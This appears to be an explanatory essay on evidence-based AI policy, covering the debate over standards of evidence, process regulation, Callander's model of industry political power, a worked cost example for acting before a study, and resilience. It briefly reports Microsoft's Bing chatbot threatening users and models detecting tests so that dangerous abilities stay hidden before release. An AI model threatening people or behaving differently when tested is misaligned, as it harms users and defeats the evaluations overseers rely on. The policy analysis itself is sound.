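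Judging each model release only by its marginal risk can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if the increase from each one looks acceptable. If ten successive releases each raise the chance of an attack by 5 per cent of its previous level, together they raise it by 63 per cent.

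In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 colleagues published an article in *Science* that put more emphasis on how governments can produce evidence. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said that deciding what counts as credible evidence is an immediate challenge because standards differ between fields. Health officials may want randomised trials, while economic officials may accept forecasts. The scholars didn't insist on either for AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, Bommasani and other experts counted prediction as evidence alongside observed harms. A government that accepts this can't dismiss a risk just because the harm hasn't happened yet.

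The scholars proposed several ways to get more evidence. Companies could reveal more about how they reduce risks. They could also let outsiders test models before release and publish the results, along with how much time and access the testers had, since a tester who had two days may have missed a fault that another would find in a month. Governments could also give legal protection to outside researchers who test models in good faith. Testing a model's safeguards often requires trying to break them, which many companies' terms of service forbid.

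### What the existing evidence leaves out

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of evidence can stop governments from passing the rules that would produce that evidence. They also think the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to publish. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

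Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can count how often a chatbot insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop, but the same chatbot may still describe members of that group in subtly worse terms. And one review found that many benchmarks meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly measured how capable the systems were.

Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle *Challenger* to show how a good record can mislead. It flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But the disaster is better seen as a case of managers not taking the evidence they had seriously enough. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and engineers at the company that made the boosters advised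 against launching in the cold, but managers overruled them.

Casper and colleagues' main historical comparison is with industries that used doubt to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside a passage from Lofgren's letter and ask readers to guess which one is about AI. They also cite similar campaigns over acid rain and the ozone layer.

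The comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, and the *Science* article makes the same point about tobacco and fossil fuels. But the comparison doesn't show that people who make this demand about AI are wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the tobacco industry was denying existing evidence, whereas independent experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings proved right, unlike the warning behind the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976.

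Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 statement for not disclosing that five of its 17 signatories had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. In October 2024 the signatories added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming the companies. The *Science* article did name several such ties. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check an argument carefully, but the argument may still be sound.

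### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these help people understand the risks.

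They list 15 measures of this kind, which fall roughly into five groups:

| What people would learn | Measures |
|---|---|
| What developers are building | Registering advanced models; documenting their size and intended uses; documenting computing power |
| How dangerous it might be | Internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; reports on plans to reduce risks |
| Whether developers could keep control of it | Documenting security; documenting shutdown procedures |
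| What happens after release | Monitoring reports; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Whether the documents are any good | A government institute; publishing redacted documents; letting courts compare companies' documents; protecting whistleblowers |

By Casper and colleagues' count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these measures. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute. Nobody had adopted the measure that would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its rivals. They consider this measure important because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers sometimes advise engineers not to describe a design fault in an email, since the other side could use it in a lawsuit. If the law required every developer to document its risks, a company couldn't protect itself by staying silent,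 and courts could ask why its precautions were worse than a rival's. Companies would probably still have lawyers edit the documents, so whistleblowers and independent tests would remain necessary.

Bommasani and colleagues objected that the computing thresholds in existing rules lacked solid evidence. Casper and colleagues reply that this matters less for a process rule. If a registration threshold is too low, they argue, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, a practically negligible burden. That seems fair for registration, but an independent risk assessment can delay a product and expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues also describe their measures as neutral about which risks matter, although a regulator is unlikely to require shutdown procedures unless it thinks developers might lose control of a system.

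The two groups agree on most of what governments should do now. Both want more disclosure, outside testing, monitoring after release, incident reports and protection for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues complained that the 2024 statement gave regulators no particular role in most of these measures, but the *Science* article called on governments to require disclosure from major companies. Newsom moved in the same direction in September 2025, when he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns.

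People still disagree about whether governments should pass strict limits, such as licences, before they have better evidence. The case for process rules doesn't settle this.

### The evidence dilemma

AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

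They trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information companies don't share. For example, some models can detect tests, so a dangerous ability may not show up before release. Models may also do well on tests but badly in use. In one study, training language models to sound warm raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points, including on medical advice, but barely changed their benchmark scores. Outsiders can't easily repeat the companies' work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

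Bengio and colleagues point out that even with better evidence, companies would still bear only part of the cost of the harm they cause, and governments would struggle to coordinate.

AI rules based on the computing power used in training show the danger of acting early. After governments set these thresholds, developers found that they could also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while answering. But companies haven't always waited for proof of harm. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These companies wanted evidence of safety, whereas Lofgren asked in her letter for evidence of danger. When tests are inconclusive, the choice between these standards determines whether to act.

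Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that governments should act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise the rules. Governments did something like this to protect the ozone layer. In 1987, while scientists were still working out what had caused the hole over Antarctica, governments agreed to halve their use of the main suspected chemicals. In 1990, with much stronger evidence, they agreed to phase them out.

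### Callander's race

This approach works only if governments can still change the rules later. Callander (2025), a political economist at Stanford, argues in *Regulating AI* that they may not be able to. The argument is a model stated in words rather than equations.

If people learn what a technology does to society mostly by using it, then faster growth in the industry helps policymakers learn sooner how to regulate it. But growth also gives the industry political power, which it can use to block or reshape regulation. Policymakers may therefore be too weak to pass the right rule by the time they know what it is.

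Economists had already studied the value of waiting. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that if people can study the harms before the industry grows, for instance in a laboratory, regulators should hold the industry back until those studies are done. Joshua Gans asks when it is worth letting people adopt AI faster so that the harms become clear sooner. These economists model whether policymakers can learn in time, and Callander also considers whether policymakers will still have the power to act.

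Some invented numbers show how this changes the best time to regulate. Suppose policymakers have a 30 per cent chance of choosing the right rule today, and this rises by 20 percentage points a year. Their chance of getting a rule passed is 90 per cent today and falls by 20 points a year:

| Years of waiting | Know the right rule | Can pass it | Pass the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 90% | 27% |
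| 1 | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 27% |

Policymakers who wait until they are 90 per cent sure do no better than if they act on a guess today. But if the industry's power grows half as fast, their chance of success after three years is 54 per cent, and waiting is the best choice. So Callander's argument depends on the two speeds, which nobody has measured.

Callander's main example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political donor in the American elections of 2024. AI companies may be following its example. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. Callander notes that an industry's political power also depends on how many votes it can deliver, where those votes are, and how much the public sympathises with it. If people blame the AI industry for lost jobs,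 it could lose political power even as it grows richer.

Callander suggests two ways to slow the AI industry's rise to political power. Legislators could give authority over AI to an independent agency now, before the industry can prevent it. Callander wonders how different finance would look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the misconduct of the 2000s. Such protection can be limited, however, as the bureau's acting director told its staff to stop work in February 2025. The other option is to keep the sources of political power in separate companies, so that the firms with the most money don't also have many employees and a popular message. This might not hinder innovation, but it would be hard to do when the same company builds the model and sells it to the public.

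### When to act before a study is finished

The costs of waiting and of acting can be compared in a small example. Suppose a government can leave AI developers alone or pass a strict rule that costs the economy 20. Nobody knows whether a certain harm is real. If it is, it will cost 100 without the rule, of which 30 comes in the first year, and the rule would prevent whatever damage is still to come. A study costs 1 and will settle the question, but it takes a year. If p is the probability that the harm is real, the expected costs are:

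do nothing: 100p

act now: 20

study first: 1 + p(30 + 20) = 1 + 50p

If no study is possible, the government should act if p is above 20 per cent. With the study available, it should do nothing if p is below 2 per cent, study first if p is between 2 and 38 per cent, and act immediately if p is higher. At 20 per cent, studying first has an expected cost of 11 instead of 20.

More generally, if the rule costs C, the study costs s and a year's delay does damage D, acting first is better when

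p > (C − s) / (C + D).

This formula leaves out the total harm of 100 because the government will prevent all harm after the first year once the study is finished. The reason to act before studying a danger is therefore the damage it could do during the study, not its size in itself. If the expected damage in the first year were 500 instead of 30, the government should act first at any probability above about 4 per cent.

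The threshold also changes if the study or the politics goes wrong:

| Situation | Act first if the harm is more likely than |
|---|---|
| The study finds the truth, and the rule is permanent | 38% |
| The study misses a real harm one time in five | 32% |
| The industry has a 40% chance of blocking the rule after a year | 27% |
| Companies withhold their data and the study learns nothing | 20% |
| The government can repeal the rule after a year, at a total cost of 5 | 14% |

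In the last case, the government does the study while the rule is in force and repeals the rule if the harm isn't real. This supports what Bommasani and colleagues said about highly committal policy, since a permanent rule needs a much higher probability of harm than a temporary one. But it also supports Casper and Callander, because waiting for evidence is worth little if companies control the evidence or can block the resulting rule.

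Officials only need to agree on whether p is above or below the threshold. If they can't agree on that, they can look for a policy that does tolerably well across many possible futures.

### Resilience and institutional reform

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose a response to AI that depends less on predicting what it will do. They published the paper on 10 November 2026 to announce STABL, a non-profit research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast that transformation happens.

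Kapoor and colleagues reject two other views. The first, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, is that superintelligent AI will overcome every obstacle. The second treats existing professions and rules as fixed and expects AI to fit around them. In medicine, for example, people with the first view expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, while people with the second reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the reply is correct but want to ask whether trials could be made faster, perhaps by replacing some of them with computer simulations.

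They also want resilience to become central to managing AI risks. Resilience is society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, isolating infected parts of a computer network and keeping backups offline. These defences depend on one another, as transport systems did after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained late because airline workers couldn't get there by road or rail.

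Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet that such measures work against AI. But resilience probably doesn't need to meet the high standard of evidence in the 2024 statement, which Bommasani and Narayanan both signed. Offline backups also help against ordinary hackers and fires, so they may be worth having even if the danger from AI turns out to be small. Institutional reforms such as weakening clinical trials should have to meet a high standard, because patients will be harmed if simulations turn out to miss side effects.

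In Kapoor and colleagues' first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They conclude that AI does much better on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics problems, than on long and messy ones. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, so this finding could soon be out of date. It also doesn't bear directly on their claim about institutions, since hospitals and courts might change slowly even if AI became excellent at research. To test that claim, researchers would have to measure how quickly organisations change once a capable system is available, which STABL plans to study.

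Slow institutions may also delay AI's benefits more than its harms. A company that uses AI to develop a drug has to wait for a regulator's approval, but a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't. Governments may therefore have less time to build defences than they would expect from AI's slow spread through hospitals and offices.
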